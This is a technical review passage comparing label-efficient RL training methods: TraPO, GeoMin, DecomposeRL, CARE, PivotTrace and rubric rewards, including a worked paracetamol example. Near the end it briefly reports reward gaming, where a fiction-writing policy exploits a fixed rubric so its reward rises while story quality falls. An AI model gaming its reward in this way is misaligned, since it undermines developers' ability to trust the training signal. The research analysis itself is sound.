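TraPO's advantage over the simple mixture in mathematics fell from 3.4 points in its own paper to 0.6 in the GeoMin paper, where it also did slightly worse than the mixture on the general tests. Many of the same people wrote both papers, including *TRAPO*'s two lead authors, so their only obvious reason to run TraPO badly would be that GeoMin is their newer method. Neither paper includes an independent team's test of either method, which matters most for the claim that GeoMin beats full labelling.

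The paper attributes TraPO's weak result to how few prompts it selects. TraPO selected only 12.3% of the prompts whose votes were right, while GeoMin selected 88.5%. The votes were right for 81.8% of the prompts TraPO selected and 89.5% of those GeoMin selected. If the unlabelled data included 1,000 prompts with correct votes, TraPO would train on 123 of them, plus 27 prompts with wrong votes. GeoMin would train on 885, plus 104 with wrong votes.

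Zhu and colleagues argue that TraPO discards good prompts because a single prompt's pass rate fluctuates too much to follow the smooth labelled average. A simpler possible explanation for the low figure is that the threshold admitted no prompts beyond the 10% of unlabelled data that TraPO always selects. Those 150 prompts would be exactly that 10% if two-thirds of all the votes were right. In that case, a looser threshold would find more of the usable prompts, with some loss of accuracy.

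GeoMin's extra calculations took 5.7% of training time. Generating responses took 46.8% and updating the weights took 36.8%. GeoMin reached its best version in 13 hours and 24 minutes on eight A100 processors, compared with 28 hours and 45 minutes for TraPO. The main difference is that GeoMin doesn't generate responses to unlabelled prompts during its first stage.

GeoMin also had the best mathematics average on two other models, versions of Llama and Qwen distilled from DeepSeek-R1. On the 8-billion-parameter Llama version it scored 51.4%, compared with 48.3% for TraPO and 47.6% for the simple mixture. On the 1.5-billion-parameter Qwen version GeoMin scored 45.3%, while TraPO scored 39.1%, below the 40.8% of the simple mixture it was supposed to improve. The AIME scores in these tests are all multiples of a thirtieth, which suggests that each model answered each of the 30 problems only once.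 If so, GeoMin's 6.7-point lead over TraPO on AIME 2024 with the Llama version is a difference of two problems.

### How much the unlabelled prompts add

A method that uses both labelled and unlabelled prompts should be compared with training on the labelled ones alone. The table lists the closest comparisons in the two papers, all from the mathematics benchmarks.

| Experiment | Labelled prompts only | With selected unlabelled prompts | Gain |
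|---|---|---|---|
| TraPO, 1,000 labelled and 3,000 unlabelled | 39.4 | 42.6 | 3.2 |
| TraPO, 4,000 labelled and 12,000 unlabelled | 43.1 | 45.6 | 2.5 |
| TraPO, 1,000 labelled and 1,000 from other subjects | 39.4 | 41.0 | 1.6 |
| GeoMin, 10% labelled | 46.2 | 47.9 | 1.7 |

For the last row, Zhu and colleagues removed GeoMin's second stage. The model still scored 46.2% in mathematics, 0.5 points below ordinary training with all the labels and 2.4 points above TraPO. When they removed the first stage instead, the score fell to 44.2%. Most of GeoMin's advantage over the simple mixture therefore seems to come from how it trains on the labelled prompts rather than from the unlabelled ones.

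The paper doesn't test ordinary GRPO on only the 10% of prompts with true answers, which would settle this. If that gave about 46%, neither stage would have contributed much. If it gave 43%, the extra weight on mixed-up prompts would account for most of the gain. This weighting might also help when every prompt has a label, which would make the comparison unfair to the fully labelled run. GeoMin reached 46.9% with 5% of the labels, 47.9% with 10% and 48.4% with 20%. Accuracy seems unlikely to then drop to 46.7% at 100% just because the remaining answers were true, so the difference in training method probably explains at least part of the result.

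Chance variation is also a problem for gains this small. In another set of experiments, Yang and colleagues trained TraPO on 1,000 prompts and varied how many had labels. The mathematics average was 39.7% with 125 labels, 40.6% with 250 and 39.1% with 500. More labels should not make a model worse, so differences of about 1.5 points can evidently arise for other reasons, such as which prompts happened to get labels. The gains of 3.2 and 2.5 points are somewhat more convincing and are consistent with TraPO's lead over random selection. But they come from one model family, and the larger depends on a single run with 1,000 labels.

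If labels are expensive enough, the selected prompts are worth using even if they add little. With 1,000 labels, TraPO came within 0.5 points of training on 4,000. If an expert charged $20 per answer, the 3,000 labels it avoided would cost $60,000, far more than about 200 hours of computation. A developer whose answers cost a few cents each would do better to buy them.

### Rewards that need no label

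Some tasks allow a different approach, in which a label affects only part of the reward. In *DECOMPOSERL*, Roy Dipta, Padia and Ferraro (2026) trained a model to check factual claims against a document. The model breaks each claim into questions, answers them from the document, and then gives a verdict of "supported" or "refuted". A label records only the right verdict, not whether the questions were sensible.

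The reward is the sum of seven parts. Programs calculate the first three and the verdict reward, and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model scores the other three.

| Part of the reward | What it measures on a labelled claim | What changes without a label |
|---|---|---|
| Format | How many of the structural rules the response follows | Nothing |
| Number of questions | How close the number is to that in GPT-5 mini's breakdown of the claim | Nothing |
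| Diversity | How little each question resembles the earlier ones | Nothing |
| Question quality | Whether the document can answer each question, the question covers one point, and the answer is faithful to the document | Nothing |
| Verdict | Whether the model's verdict matches the label | Dropped |
| Coverage | Whether the judge can work out the right verdict from the answers alone | Becomes agreement with the majority verdict |
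| Necessity | Whether each answer helps the judge reach the right verdict | Becomes whether removing the answer changes the judge's verdict |

The question-quality score multiplies its three criteria, so a well-phrased question scores zero if its answer contradicts the document. If the model responds that it doesn't know the answer, the program leaves out the faithfulness criterion, so that response doesn't lower the score.

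To score a question's necessity, the judge checks the claim twice, once with all the answers and once without the answer to that question. Suppose the claim is that a library opened in 1905 and that Anna Berg designed it, while the document names another architect. The model asks when the library opened and who designed it. Without the answer about the architect, the judge no longer refutes the claim, so that question is necessary and scores +1. The question about the date is redundant and scores +½, because the judge reaches the right verdict without it. A question scores −1 if the judge is wrong with its answer and right without it, and 0 if the judge is wrong either way. The response gets the score of its lowest-scoring question, here +½.

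Without a label, the program can't distinguish a helpful change of verdict from a harmful one. A misleading answer that turns a right verdict into a wrong one scores −1 on a labelled claim. On an unlabelled claim it scores 1, the same as a necessary answer. The question-quality score may catch the mistake if the answer contradicts the document, but not if the answer is accurate and irrelevant.

The majority vote also behaves differently when only two verdicts are possible. Wrong answers to a mathematics problem are often scattered, so even a wrong vote correctly gives most wrong rollouts a reward of 0. With two verdicts, all wrong rollouts agree, so a wrong vote rewards every one of them, and Gupta and Joshi's factor $J$ is −1. If votes are right on 84% of claims, roughly the untrained model's accuracy on familiar types of claim, $J$ averages $0.84-0.16=0.68$ for this part of the reward.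 This is considerably higher than in hard mathematics, where many votes are wrong.

Roy Dipta and colleagues trained Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct on 5,464 claims and tested it on eleven benchmarks. They report balanced accuracy, the average of the accuracies on supported and refuted claims.

| Model | Nine benchmarks similar to the training data | Two other benchmarks |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained, gives a verdict directly | 83.7 | 63.7 |
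| Untrained, reasons first | 83.3 | 68.5 |
| DecomposeRL, 10% of claims labelled | 84.6 | 69.7 |
| DecomposeRL, all claims labelled | 86.3 | 69.8 |

With only about 546 labels, 10% of the total, the model averaged 1.7 points lower on the first nine benchmarks than it did with all the labels. Training with all the labels had raised that average by only 2.6 points over the untrained model, so the 10% version kept 0.9 points, or about a third of the gain. On the other two benchmarks it lost 0.1 points and kept nearly all of the gain, which was only 1.3 points over the untrained model that reasons first. The stronger argument for the method may be that a reader can inspect the questions and answers behind each verdict.

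The team tested the separate rewards by removing them one at a time while keeping all the labels. On the two other benchmarks, removing the diversity reward lowered scores by 3.2 points, question quality by 2.0 and the number of questions by 1.7, so rewards that need no label seem to help. Removing necessity lowered scores by 4.8 points and coverage by 3.9; these are two of the rewards that become less reliable without a label. On the first nine benchmarks, none of these changes lowered scores by more than 0.7 points.

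As with GeoMin, there is no result for training on the labelled 10% alone, so those 546 claims might have given much the same accuracy without the other 4,900 or so. The team chose its claims from a pool that included the training portion of LLM-AggreFact, one of the two other benchmarks. That benchmark is therefore a weaker test of unfamiliar material than the paper's term "out-of-domain" implies.

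Running the judge is the method's main computational burden during training. By a rough count, a response with three questions needs 13 judgments: one verdict based on all the answers, three verdicts each with one answer missing, and nine judgments of question quality. The model doesn't need the judge after training.

The 10% figure also understates how many labels went into the experiment. To choose the 5,464 claims from about 155,000, the team used another model's confidence in the correct verdict to remove claims that were too easy or probably mislabelled. It then kept nearly equal numbers of supported and refuted claims. Both steps require a label for every claim, so a developer who had labels for only a tenth of the data could not have built this training set.

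## Buying true answers for selected prompts during training

TraPO and GeoMin start with true answers for a fixed set of prompts and then decide which majority votes to trust on the rest. A developer who pays for each answer could also choose which answers to buy. If the vote on a prompt is already right, buying the true answer wastes money because it produces the same rewards. This is common. *Smart Picks in the Dark* (2026) reports that the model already gave consistent, correct responses to more than 67% of the prompts randomly selected for labelling.

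Wang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *When Self-Belief Misleads*, study how to make this choice during training. At each step, the model writes several rollouts for every prompt in a batch, and a program decides which true answers to buy. In the main experiments, the budget limits purchases to 20% of all the prompts drawn during training. The aim is to get the best checkpoint, or saved version of the model, from any point in the run. Identifying that checkpoint takes some further true answers, which the budget doesn't count.

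Choosing which examples to label is called active learning, and the team believes this is the first such problem posed for RLVR. *Learn More with Less* (Yi, Hu and colleagues, 2026) had applied active learning to RLVR a few months earlier. A small Qwen model trained on a tenth of the prompts in MATH scored between 30.4% and 31.1% with classic selection methods, and 31.0% with random selection. The paper's own method matched training on the full dataset with 30% of the data. However, it selects prompts by comparing the model's uncertainty about each response with whether the response is correct, so it needs the true answers before it can select. It therefore reduces training but not labelling, and the newer team's claim holds in the narrow sense of choosing which prompts to label.

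### Masking the wrong votes

Wang and colleagues first investigated why training on majority votes collapses. They trained Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4 and 8 billion parameters on *DAPO*'s 17,398 problems, using three kinds of label:

- the true answer to every prompt;
- the majority vote on every prompt;
- the majority vote, with wrong votes masked. A program compared each vote with the stored answer and gave the prompt zero weight if they differed.

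With unmasked votes, accuracy rose and then fell rapidly. The share of correct votes was already declining before the fall. With the wrong votes masked, accuracy stayed stable. The team saw the same pattern with Microsoft's Phi4-mini-instruct and on logic puzzles.

The masked run still used the model's own votes and updated them throughout training, so self-labelling alone evidently doesn't cause the collapse. Masking also removes the incentive to answer 1 to every question. But the masked run trained on fewer prompts per step, which might itself delay a collapse. Masking the same number of votes at random would have tested this. Masking requires knowing every true answer, so it helps diagnose the problem but doesn't save any labels.

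### The Corrective Advantage Gap

Correcting some wrong votes changes the update more than correcting others. The Corrective Advantage Gap measures this change. If $A_g$ is the advantage of rollout $g$ under the true answer and $\tilde A_g$ is its advantage under the vote, the gap for a group of $G$ rollouts is the distance between the two lists of advantages:

$$s=\|A-\tilde A\|_2=\sqrt{\sum_{g=1}^{G}(A_g-\tilde A_g)^2}$$

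If the vote is right, the gap is zero. In the earlier group, five of eight rollouts agree on a wrong answer, so the vote gives those five an advantage of +0.77 each and the other three −1.29 each. The table shows the true advantages, which depend on how many of the other three are correct.

| Correct rollouts among the other three | True advantage, wrong majority | True advantage, correct rollouts | True advantage, other wrong rollouts | Gap |
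|---|---|---|---|---|
| Three | −0.77 | +1.29 | – | 5.66 |
| One | −0.38 | +2.65 | −0.38 | 4.88 |
| None | 0 | – | 0 | 2.83 |

Buying the true answer exactly reverses the update when all three rollouts are correct. When only one is correct, the true answer strongly reinforces that rollout, which the vote would have pushed down.

The true answer is worth least when none of the eight rollouts is correct. All eight are then marked wrong, so the prompt provides no training signal. Buying the answer only prevents the wrong update, which the developer could have prevented for free by dropping the prompt.

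The gap takes a limited range of values. If $m$ rollouts form the wrong majority and $k$ others are correct, with $k$ at least 1, the formula simplifies to

$$s=\sqrt{2G\left(1+\sqrt{\frac{mk}{(G-m)(G-k)}}\right)}$$

For eight rollouts, this gap is always between 4.28 and 5.66. If no rollout is correct, the gap is 2.83, or zero if all eight give the same wrong answer, because a unanimous vote produces no update either. Ranking prompts by this gap therefore mostly separates groups that contain a correct rollout from groups that don't.

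A theorem in the paper relates the gap $s$ to the angle between the update from the vote and the update from the true answer. In the simplest case, the cosine of this angle is $1-s^2/(2G)$, which is −1 for a gap of 5.66 and −0.49 for a gap of 4.88. In general, the theorem gives only an upper limit on the cosine, and this limit depends on a number $\kappa$ that measures how unevenly the rollouts' gradients are spread. If $\kappa$ is 10 instead of 1, a gap of 4.88 allows a cosine as high as +0.55, so the update from the vote could still point in a broadly correct direction. The theorem doesn't cover groups without a correct rollout, because the true answer then gives a zero update, which has no direction.

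The experiments give better support. Wang and colleagues compared four ways of choosing which wrong votes to correct with the same budget: at random, by how widely the rollouts' answers varied, by how improbable the responses were, and by the exact gap. Choosing by the exact gap gave the largest improvement and mostly prevented collapse, while the other runs still collapsed. However, calculating the exact gap requires the true answer, so a developer can't use it to decide whether to buy that answer.

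### How CARE chooses

CARE (correction-aware reliability estimation) predicts the gap from information available before the purchase. Two small neural networks, called classifiers, make the predictions.

1. The model writes eight rollouts for each of the 64 prompts in a batch, and a program takes the majority votes.
2. The program collects features of each group. These include the model's hidden states, the lengths of the responses, the share that contain a usable answer, and how the votes divide among the answers.
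3. The first classifier estimates the probability that each vote is right. CARE keeps the votes with the highest estimates, a quarter of the batch in most experiments, and multiplies their advantages by the estimated probability.
4. For the other prompts, the second classifier estimates how many of the rollouts outside the majority are correct. It gives a probability for each possible number, and the program uses these to calculate an expected gap.
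5. The program buys the true answers for the prompts with the highest expected gaps, up to the budget.
6. It drops the remaining prompts.
7. GRPO updates the model on the kept votes and the bought answers. The bought answers also train both classifiers, along with some from earlier steps.

With a 20% budget, CARE keeps the votes on 16 of the 64 prompts, buys about 13 answers and drops about 35 prompts. It keeps no votes during a warm-up period, because the first classifier has not yet learned to judge them.

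In the group with a majority of five, suppose the second classifier gives a 50% chance that none of the other rollouts is correct, 30% that one is, and 20% that all three are. The expected gap is $0.5\times2.83+0.3\times4.88+0.2\times5.66=4.01$. CARE would buy the answer for this group before the answer for a group in which almost certainly no rollout was correct.

The gap compares buying an answer with training on the wrong vote. CARE doesn't train on votes it flags as unreliable, so the more relevant comparison is with dropping the prompt. Compared with dropping the prompt, buying an answer is about as useful for the group with three correct rollouts as for the group with one, because GRPO's division by the standard deviation gives both vectors of true advantages the same norm. Predicting whether a group contains any correct rollout might therefore work almost as well as predicting the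 gap.

A more serious weakness is that CARE never buys answers for the votes it keeps, so after the warm-up neither classifier gets a true answer for the prompts that the first classifier rates most reliable. If the model began to make the same mistake confidently on many prompts, the first classifier might keep accepting it. Buying answers for a few randomly chosen kept votes would help detect this.

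### Results with a 20% budget

The table gives average accuracy on six mathematics benchmarks and on logic puzzles about people who either always lie or always tell the truth. The random and exact-gap methods buy true answers for 20% of the prompts and train on the majority vote for the remaining prompts.

| Task and model | Before training | Majority vote | Random | Exact gap | CARE | All true answers |
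|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics, Qwen3-1.7B | 14.9 | 23.2 | 22.9 | 22.8 | 25.7 | 26.7 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-4B | 14.7 | 32.0 | 32.2 | 35.0 | 37.1 | 41.1 |
| Mathematics, Qwen3-8B | 25.4 | 36.5 | 35.5 | 39.5 | 43.6 | 44.6 |
| Mathematics, Phi4-mini | 15.6 | 26.3 | 26.2 | 27.6 | 30.1 | 30.1 |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-1.7B | 0.8 | 3.6 | 6.4 | 14.7 | 21.0 | 20.9 |
| Puzzles, Qwen3-4B | 4.5 | 26.3 | 29.6 | 71.4 | 85.3 | 90.2 |
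| Puzzles, Qwen3-8B | 12.4 | 9.4 | 10.5 | 82.9 | 91.0 | 92.7 |
| Puzzles, Phi4-mini | 9.5 | 24.4 | 22.9 | 34.3 | 40.0 | 41.3 |

CARE beats majority voting and random labelling in every row. In mathematics, it closes at least 55% of the gap between majority voting and full labelling. On the puzzles, majority voting left the 8-billion-parameter model worse than before training, while CARE almost matched full labelling.

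CARE also beats selection by the exact gap, although it only estimates the gap. This is probably because the exact-gap method buys a fifth of the answers and then trains on all the remaining votes, including wrong ones, whereas CARE drops the votes it rates least reliable. The random baseline also trains on all the remaining votes. When Wang and colleagues trained only on the bought answers, every baseline improved, and CARE beat most of them in mathematics with the Qwen models, though the paper shows that comparison only as curves. CARE's advantage over ordinary RLVR on a random fifth of the prompts is therefore smaller than the table suggests.

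Both classifiers helped in the ablations. Accuracy fell with all three Qwen models when the team removed the kept votes, and it also fell when they bought answers at random from the prompts with unreliable votes. Predicting the gap directly, instead of the number of correct rollouts, also worked less well. But the kept votes aren't always necessary. With the smallest Qwen model on the puzzles, CARE matched full labelling using only bought answers.

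The team chose that share by hand for each model and task, which takes more labelled data. It used 10% for the smallest model in mathematics, because its first classifier was less accurate, and 25% for the others. With true answers for 40% of the prompts, the smallest model matched full labelling, and with 80% it did better. That lead may be due to chance or to the effect of dropping prompts, since true answers for the last fifth should not make a model worse.

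The results tables give no range across repeated runs. They may also contain a copying error, since two other baselines have identical puzzle scores in five of six columns for the smallest model. Such an error wouldn't affect the figures for CARE.

Training makes two passes through 17,398 problems, and the 20% figure counts a prompt twice if CARE buys its answer in both passes. The budget therefore allows about 6,960 purchases. If CARE chose different prompts in each pass, it would need true answers for 40% of the dataset. The paper doesn't report how many different answers CARE used.

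### DE-Venus and choosing before training

Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *DE-Venus*, combine existing methods for saving labels in one software framework, built on the open training library verl. Several of the same researchers developed TraPO and GeoMin. The September 2026 paper divides the methods into three modules:

- *Active data selection* decides before training which prompts to label, which to use without a label and which to discard.
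- *Weak supervision construction* creates rewards for unlabelled prompts during training. It includes majority voting, confidence rewards, and a method that compares the answers to a question with the answers to a rewritten version of it.
- *Training-time supervision refinement* removes, reweights or corrects unreliable labels. It includes TraPO and GeoMin.

A developer can use any of these modules alone, and the paper's main results come from separate configurations. With DE-Venus, unlike with CARE, the developer buys the answers before training starts.

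*Smart Picks in the Dark* mainly uses a method called PivotTrace to choose which prompts should get true answers. The model writes one response to each question, and a program counts the "pivots", where the model abandons a line of reasoning and tries another. The program finds pivots using the model's attention weights, which determine how much each token draws on earlier ones. A pivot receives unusually strong attention from tokens 20 to 100 positions later. Responses with more pivots are more likely to be wrong.

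To set its thresholds, the method buys answers to 100 questions spread across the ranking and measures the model's accuracy on them. It then buys answers for the part of the ranking where accuracy is below about 30%, uses majority votes where it is between 30% and 70%, and discards the easier questions. The table gives the averages for Qwen3-4B-Base on the same kinds of benchmark that *TRAPO* used.

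| Selection method | Answers bought | Prompts used | Mathematics | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 29.3% | 57.9% | 46.4 | 61.2 |
| Disagreement among rollouts | 29.3% | 57.9% | 47.9 | 60.7 |
| PivotTrace | 29.3% | 57.9% | 49.5 | 64.9 |
| None (all prompts labelled) | 100% | 100% | 49.2 | 64.3 |

PivotTrace clearly beats random selection, but its small lead over full labelling could be due to chance. When the team kept all the prompts in training, 4,136 answers chosen by PivotTrace gave a mathematics score of 48.9%, compared with 47.7% for 8,272 randomly chosen answers.

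Pikus, Tiwari and Ye (2025), in *Hard Examples Are All You Need*, also found that hard prompts are the most useful to label. On school mathematics problems, training on the hardest tenth raised a 4-billion-parameter model's accuracy by 34.2 points, compared with 29.5 for a random tenth and 3.5 for the easiest. Hard prompts kept producing groups with both right and wrong rollouts, while the model soon solved the easy ones every time. However, the team measured difficulty using the true answers, and the model could already solve some of the hard problems. On competition problems, the hardest prompts may have no correct rollouts, which would make a bought answer useless until the model improves.

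*DE-Venus*'s other headline result on public benchmarks, for GeoMin with 10% of the answers, isn't a replication because it uses the scores from GeoMin's own paper. The only difference is the score for full labelling on the general tests, which is 69.0% in *DE-Venus* and 70.0% in the earlier paper. GeoMin's 69.5% is therefore above full labelling in *DE-Venus* but below it in the earlier paper.

Yang and colleagues made a comparison missing from the GeoMin paper, using a business task: choosing credit limits for loan applicants, with 500 labelled examples and 1,000 unlabelled ones. They set the score for training on the labelled examples alone to 100. Adding the unlabelled examples gave 97 with majority votes or an entropy reward, 111 with TraPO and 114 with GeoMin. This supports selecting votes instead of using them all, but the actual accuracies aren't reported. If the labelled-only model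 scored 40%, a relative score of 114 would mean 45.6%.

In two other business tests, the framework reduced the training data, which mostly saved computation. For a medical assistant learning to respond with empathy, it removed 28% of the examples, keeping only those whose reward rose between two passes. The assistant then gained 2.7 index points, compared with 4.6 when trained on all the data. For safety training, the framework kept 13% of one set of examples and 31% of another, and training converged in 63% to 75% fewer steps with little loss on the main safety measures.

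### What a real answer costs

When CARE "buys" an answer in these experiments, the program reads it from the dataset. The answer arrives immediately, costs nothing and is nearly always right. Real experts take time to answer, and CARE requires their answers throughout training.

CARE's run with the 4-billion-parameter model took 22.2 hours, or about 2.4 minutes per step, with 13 answers bought in each step. If 13 experts worked in parallel and each took ten minutes per answer, the wait would add about 91 hours and leave the processors idle for four-fifths of the run. The program could work on other prompts while it waited, but the delayed rollouts would then come from an older version of the model. Wang and colleagues didn't test delayed answers. PivotTrace avoids the delay because the experts can finish before training starts.

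The delay matters less if answers are expensive. At $20 each, labelling all 17,398 problems would cost about $348,000, while buying 6,960 answers would cost about $139,000. The extra 91 hours on eight processors would add about $2,200 at $3 per processor-hour. At five cents per answer, full labelling would cost only $870, so the delay would cost more than CARE would save by buying fewer answers.

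Experts also make mistakes. Zhu and Kang (2026), in *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, checked 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions paired with human-written database queries, and found that 372 needed correcting. One author made each correction and another verified it. Models trained on the original versions were 5% to 12% less accurate than models trained on the corrected ones. Checking every answer this way would add considerably to the cost of labelling.

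In mathematics, replacing 10% of the answers with wrong ones written by a model lowered accuracy by 1.5%, and replacing all of them lowered it by 9.8%. Cai and colleagues' forward correction, which assumes a fixed error rate, did not significantly help when half the answers were wrong. Zhu and Kang also found that at least 16% of the "wrong" labels in Shao and colleagues' experiments were actually right. After they removed these labels, training on wrong answers worked no better than rewarding the correct format.

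An expert's wrong answer does more harm when the model makes the same mistake. Suppose five rollouts answer 12, three answer 15, and 15 is right. If the expert answers 14, every rollout gets a reward of 0 and the money is wasted. If the expert answers 12, CARE reinforces the wrong majority at full strength and also trains its classifiers on the mistake. CARE buys answers to questions where the vote is predicted to be wrong. Those questions are probably harder for experts too, so the purchased answers may contain more errors than answers to randomly chosen questions would.

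DE-Venus includes online label refinement, which can replace a label when the majority answer differs from it, stays the same over time and becomes more common. With half the labels wrong, this raised mathematics accuracy by 8.8 points when the wrong labels were answers the model rarely gave, and by 6.4 points when they were the model's own mistakes. When 90% of the labels were the model's own mistakes, the method recovered little. It also can't detect an error that the expert and the majority share, because the label then matches the majority answer.

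## Medical and other open-ended prompts, scored by rubrics

Obtaining a true answer helps only if the prompt has one. Suppose an adult with a headache has taken eight 500-milligram paracetamol (acetaminophen) tablets since the morning and asks a model whether two more would be safe this evening. Replies can't be graded by comparing them with a stored answer, but a doctor could easily list what a good reply should contain. For instance, it should tell the person to take no more paracetamol today, because eight tablets is the usual daily limit.

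Such a list is a rubric, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria*, a survey by Chen, Han and colleagues (2026), defines as a set of criteria that are written in words, organised, separate from one another and checkable one at a time. For training, a language model judges each response against the criteria, and GRPO uses the combined result as the reward.

### From one criterion to several

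The method in Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, works like this:

1. A language model reads a prompt and its reference answer, and writes a rubric for that prompt. The team, at the data company Scale AI, used GPT-4o for about 20,000 medical prompts and OpenAI's o3-mini for about 20,000 science prompts. The rubrics average 7.5 criteria.
2. The same model labels each criterion as essential, important, optional or a pitfall, meaning a common mistake to avoid. The team gives these labels weights of 1.0, 0.7, 0.3 and 0.9.
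3. The policy, Qwen2.5-7B, writes 16 responses to the prompt.
4. A judge, GPT-4o mini, decides whether each response meets each criterion.
5. The reward is the weight of the criteria that the response meets, divided by the total weight.

No expert writes criteria for these prompts. The reference answers, which come from experts or stronger models, stand in for expert advice. If criterion $j$ has weight $w_j$, and $c_j$ is 1 when the response meets it and 0 otherwise, the reward is

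$$r=\frac{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_jc_j}{\sum_{j=1}^{k}w_j}$$

An exact-match verifier is the special case of a rubric with one criterion, "the final answer equals the reference answer", which a program checks. Each sum then has one term, and the reward is 1 or 0.

The table applies the formula to four invented replies about the paracetamol.

| Criterion | Weight | Reply A | Reply B | Reply C | Reply D |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
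| Says to take no more paracetamol today (essential) | 1.0 | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
| Lists warning signs that need urgent care (important) | 0.7 | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| Suggests rest and water (optional) | 0.3 | Yes | No | Yes | Yes |
| Avoids recommending another product that contains paracetamol (pitfall) | 0.9 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |
| Reward | | 1.00 | 0.66 | 0.66 | 0.45 |
| Advantage | | +1.57 | −0.17 | −0.17 | −1.22 |

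Reply D tells the person to stop, rest and drink water, but suggests a cold remedy that contains paracetamol. It meets criteria worth 1.0 and 0.3 out of a total of 2.9, so its reward is 1.3/2.9, or 0.45.

Replies B and C get the same reward. B gives only the essential advice. C says that two more tablets are fine, which is the one thing it must not say, but regains the lost points by mentioning warning signs, rest and water. A weighted sum allows this whenever the smaller criteria together carry enough weight to offset the serious error.

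The judge's mistakes affect the reward much as a single verifier's do. If its error rates $\rho^+$ and $\rho^-$ are the same for every criterion, a response whose true reward is $r$ gets $\rho^+ + Jr$ on average, which shrinks the differences between responses without changing their order. In practice, some criteria are harder to judge than others, so the order can change.

Gunjal and colleagues also tried giving the judge the whole rubric at once and asking for a single rating from 1 to 10. This "implicit" version did best overall and needs no numerical weights, but a developer can't see which criteria a response failed.

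### Results on HealthBench and GPQA

The main medical test was HealthBench, a set of 5,000 health conversations. Physicians wrote about 48,000 criteria, specific to each conversation, and a language model decides which of them a response meets. The implicit version scored up to 31% higher on HealthBench than training on the judge's overall rating without a rubric, and up to 7% higher on GPQA-Diamond. It also did slightly better than training on a rating based on comparison with the reference answer. Using the same four generic criteria for every prompt worked less well than using rubrics written for each prompt.

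Both percentages are relative. If the overall rating led to a HealthBench score of 24%, a 31% gain would raise it to about 31%. On GPQA-Diamond, a 7% gain from a score of 35% would mean about five more correct answers out of 198. The team averaged ten runs with the options in different orders, but the error bars cover only the variation between runs, so the GPQA result could easily be due to the choice of questions.

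A second experiment trained on 3,500 HealthBench prompts and tested on 1,000 others.

| Training method | Information from a reference answer | HealthBench score (%) |
|---|---|---|
| Supervised fine-tuning on expert answers | Yes | 20.4 |
| Judge's overall rating | No | 23.9 |
| Judge's rating against the reference answer | Yes | 31.7 |
| Model-written rubric | No | 32.0 |
| Model-written rubric | Yes | 35.9 |
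| Physicians' rubric | – | 34.8 |

In the fairest comparisons, between methods with the same information, a rubric added 8.1 points without a reference answer and 4.2 points with one. The paper describes even its weakest rubric method as significantly better than the comparison method that had a reference answer, but the lead is 0.3 points. Gaps of about a point mean little, including the one between the model's rubrics and the physicians', because what appears to be the same training set-up scored 35.9% in this table and 37.2% in another.

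Rubrics seem to help more because they break the judgment into parts than because a stronger model wrote them. When Qwen-7B-Instruct wrote the rubrics without reference answers, the policy still scored 31.9%, compared with 34.2% when GPT-4o wrote them.

The weights mattered less than expected. Training on the full rubric gave 37.2% and on essential criteria alone 34.9%, but removing the labels that set the weights gave 38.8%. Removing the pitfalls made no difference. Gunjal and colleagues suggest that useful pitfalls are hard for a model to anticipate. The wording of the pitfalls may be another problem. In one published rubric, for a patient whose blood is too acidic, the pitfall is that the response "does not mention" the risks of correcting the acidity too quickly. Gunjal and colleagues say that meeting a pitfall criterion should count in a response's favour, so this one, taken literally,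 would reward leaving the warning out.

### Criteria drawn from the model's own responses

Jayalath, Goel and colleagues (2026), in *Compute as Teacher*, remove the reference answer as well. They begin with the policy's own rollouts:

1. The policy writes eight responses to a prompt.
2. A frozen copy of the original model reads all eight, without the prompt, and merges them into one response, the pseudo-reference.
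3. The same frozen copy writes at least five yes-or-no criteria that describe the pseudo-reference.
4. GPT-4o checks each rollout against each criterion, and the reward is the share that it meets.

Majority voting can only pick an existing answer, while merging can combine a warning from one response with a dose from another. In a test of two models on MATH-500, the merged answer differed from the majority vote on 4.8% and 7.4% of problems, and was right in 86% and 82% of those cases. Health advice has no equivalent check. If most of the rollouts tell the person with the headache that two more tablets are fine, the merged reply will probably say so too, and the criteria will then reward the mistake.

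The team trained on HealthBench conversations without using the physicians' criteria, then used those criteria to score responses to 500 other conversations. The table gives scores as percentages, with standard errors of about one point. The last column shows the scores from training that did use the physicians' criteria.

| Model | Before training | Merged response, no training | Compute as Teacher | Physicians' criteria |
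|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B | 35 | 39 | 43 | 39 |
| Qwen 3 4B | 39 | 42 | 43 | 43 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 29 | 32 | 38 | 40 |

The method improves every model, and its criteria do about as well as the physicians'. The paper's headline gain of up to 30% is again relative, and corresponds to Llama's rise of nine points. The trained model also writes only one response, while merging requires eight responses and a ninth to combine them. However, another table in the paper lists 44% for Qwen's merged responses, one point above the trained model, so training may not have beaten merging for Qwen.

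Deriving the criteria from a merged pseudo-reference accounts for less than half of Llama's nine-point gain. When the frozen model wrote the criteria from the question alone, Llama still gained five points, reaching 34%.

The paper's comparison with a judge that uses no criteria is weak because that judge had to decide, as strictly as possible, whether a response was equivalent to the pseudo-reference. Two good pieces of advice are rarely equivalent, so Llama's drop to 18% is unsurprising. Gunjal and colleagues' 1-to-10 rating would have been a better baseline.

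A reward that counts criteria also encourages long responses, because each extra sentence might meet another criterion, so Jayalath and colleagues applied a penalty of −1 to responses longer than 750 tokens. Progress also stops once the rollouts become similar, because merging eight nearly identical responses produces another response like them.

### Pairwise comparisons and changing criteria

A policy can learn to exploit a fixed rubric. Motwani, Krishnan and colleagues (2026) saw this in *Rubric Curriculum RL* when they trained Qwen3-4B to write fiction. The reward under a fixed rubric rose steadily, but the share of stories that an outside judge preferred to the original model's did not improve consistently. When they trained on a single criterion, overall story quality peaked after about 100 steps and then fell, even though the model kept improving on that criterion.

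Their method makes two changes. The judge, a frozen copy of the original model, compares rollouts in pairs on one criterion at a time. Training also starts with one criterion and adds another at regular intervals. With $G$ rollouts and $k$ criteria in use, the reward for rollout $i$ is

$$r_i=\sum_{m=1}^{k}w_m\,\frac{b_{i,m}}{G-1}$$

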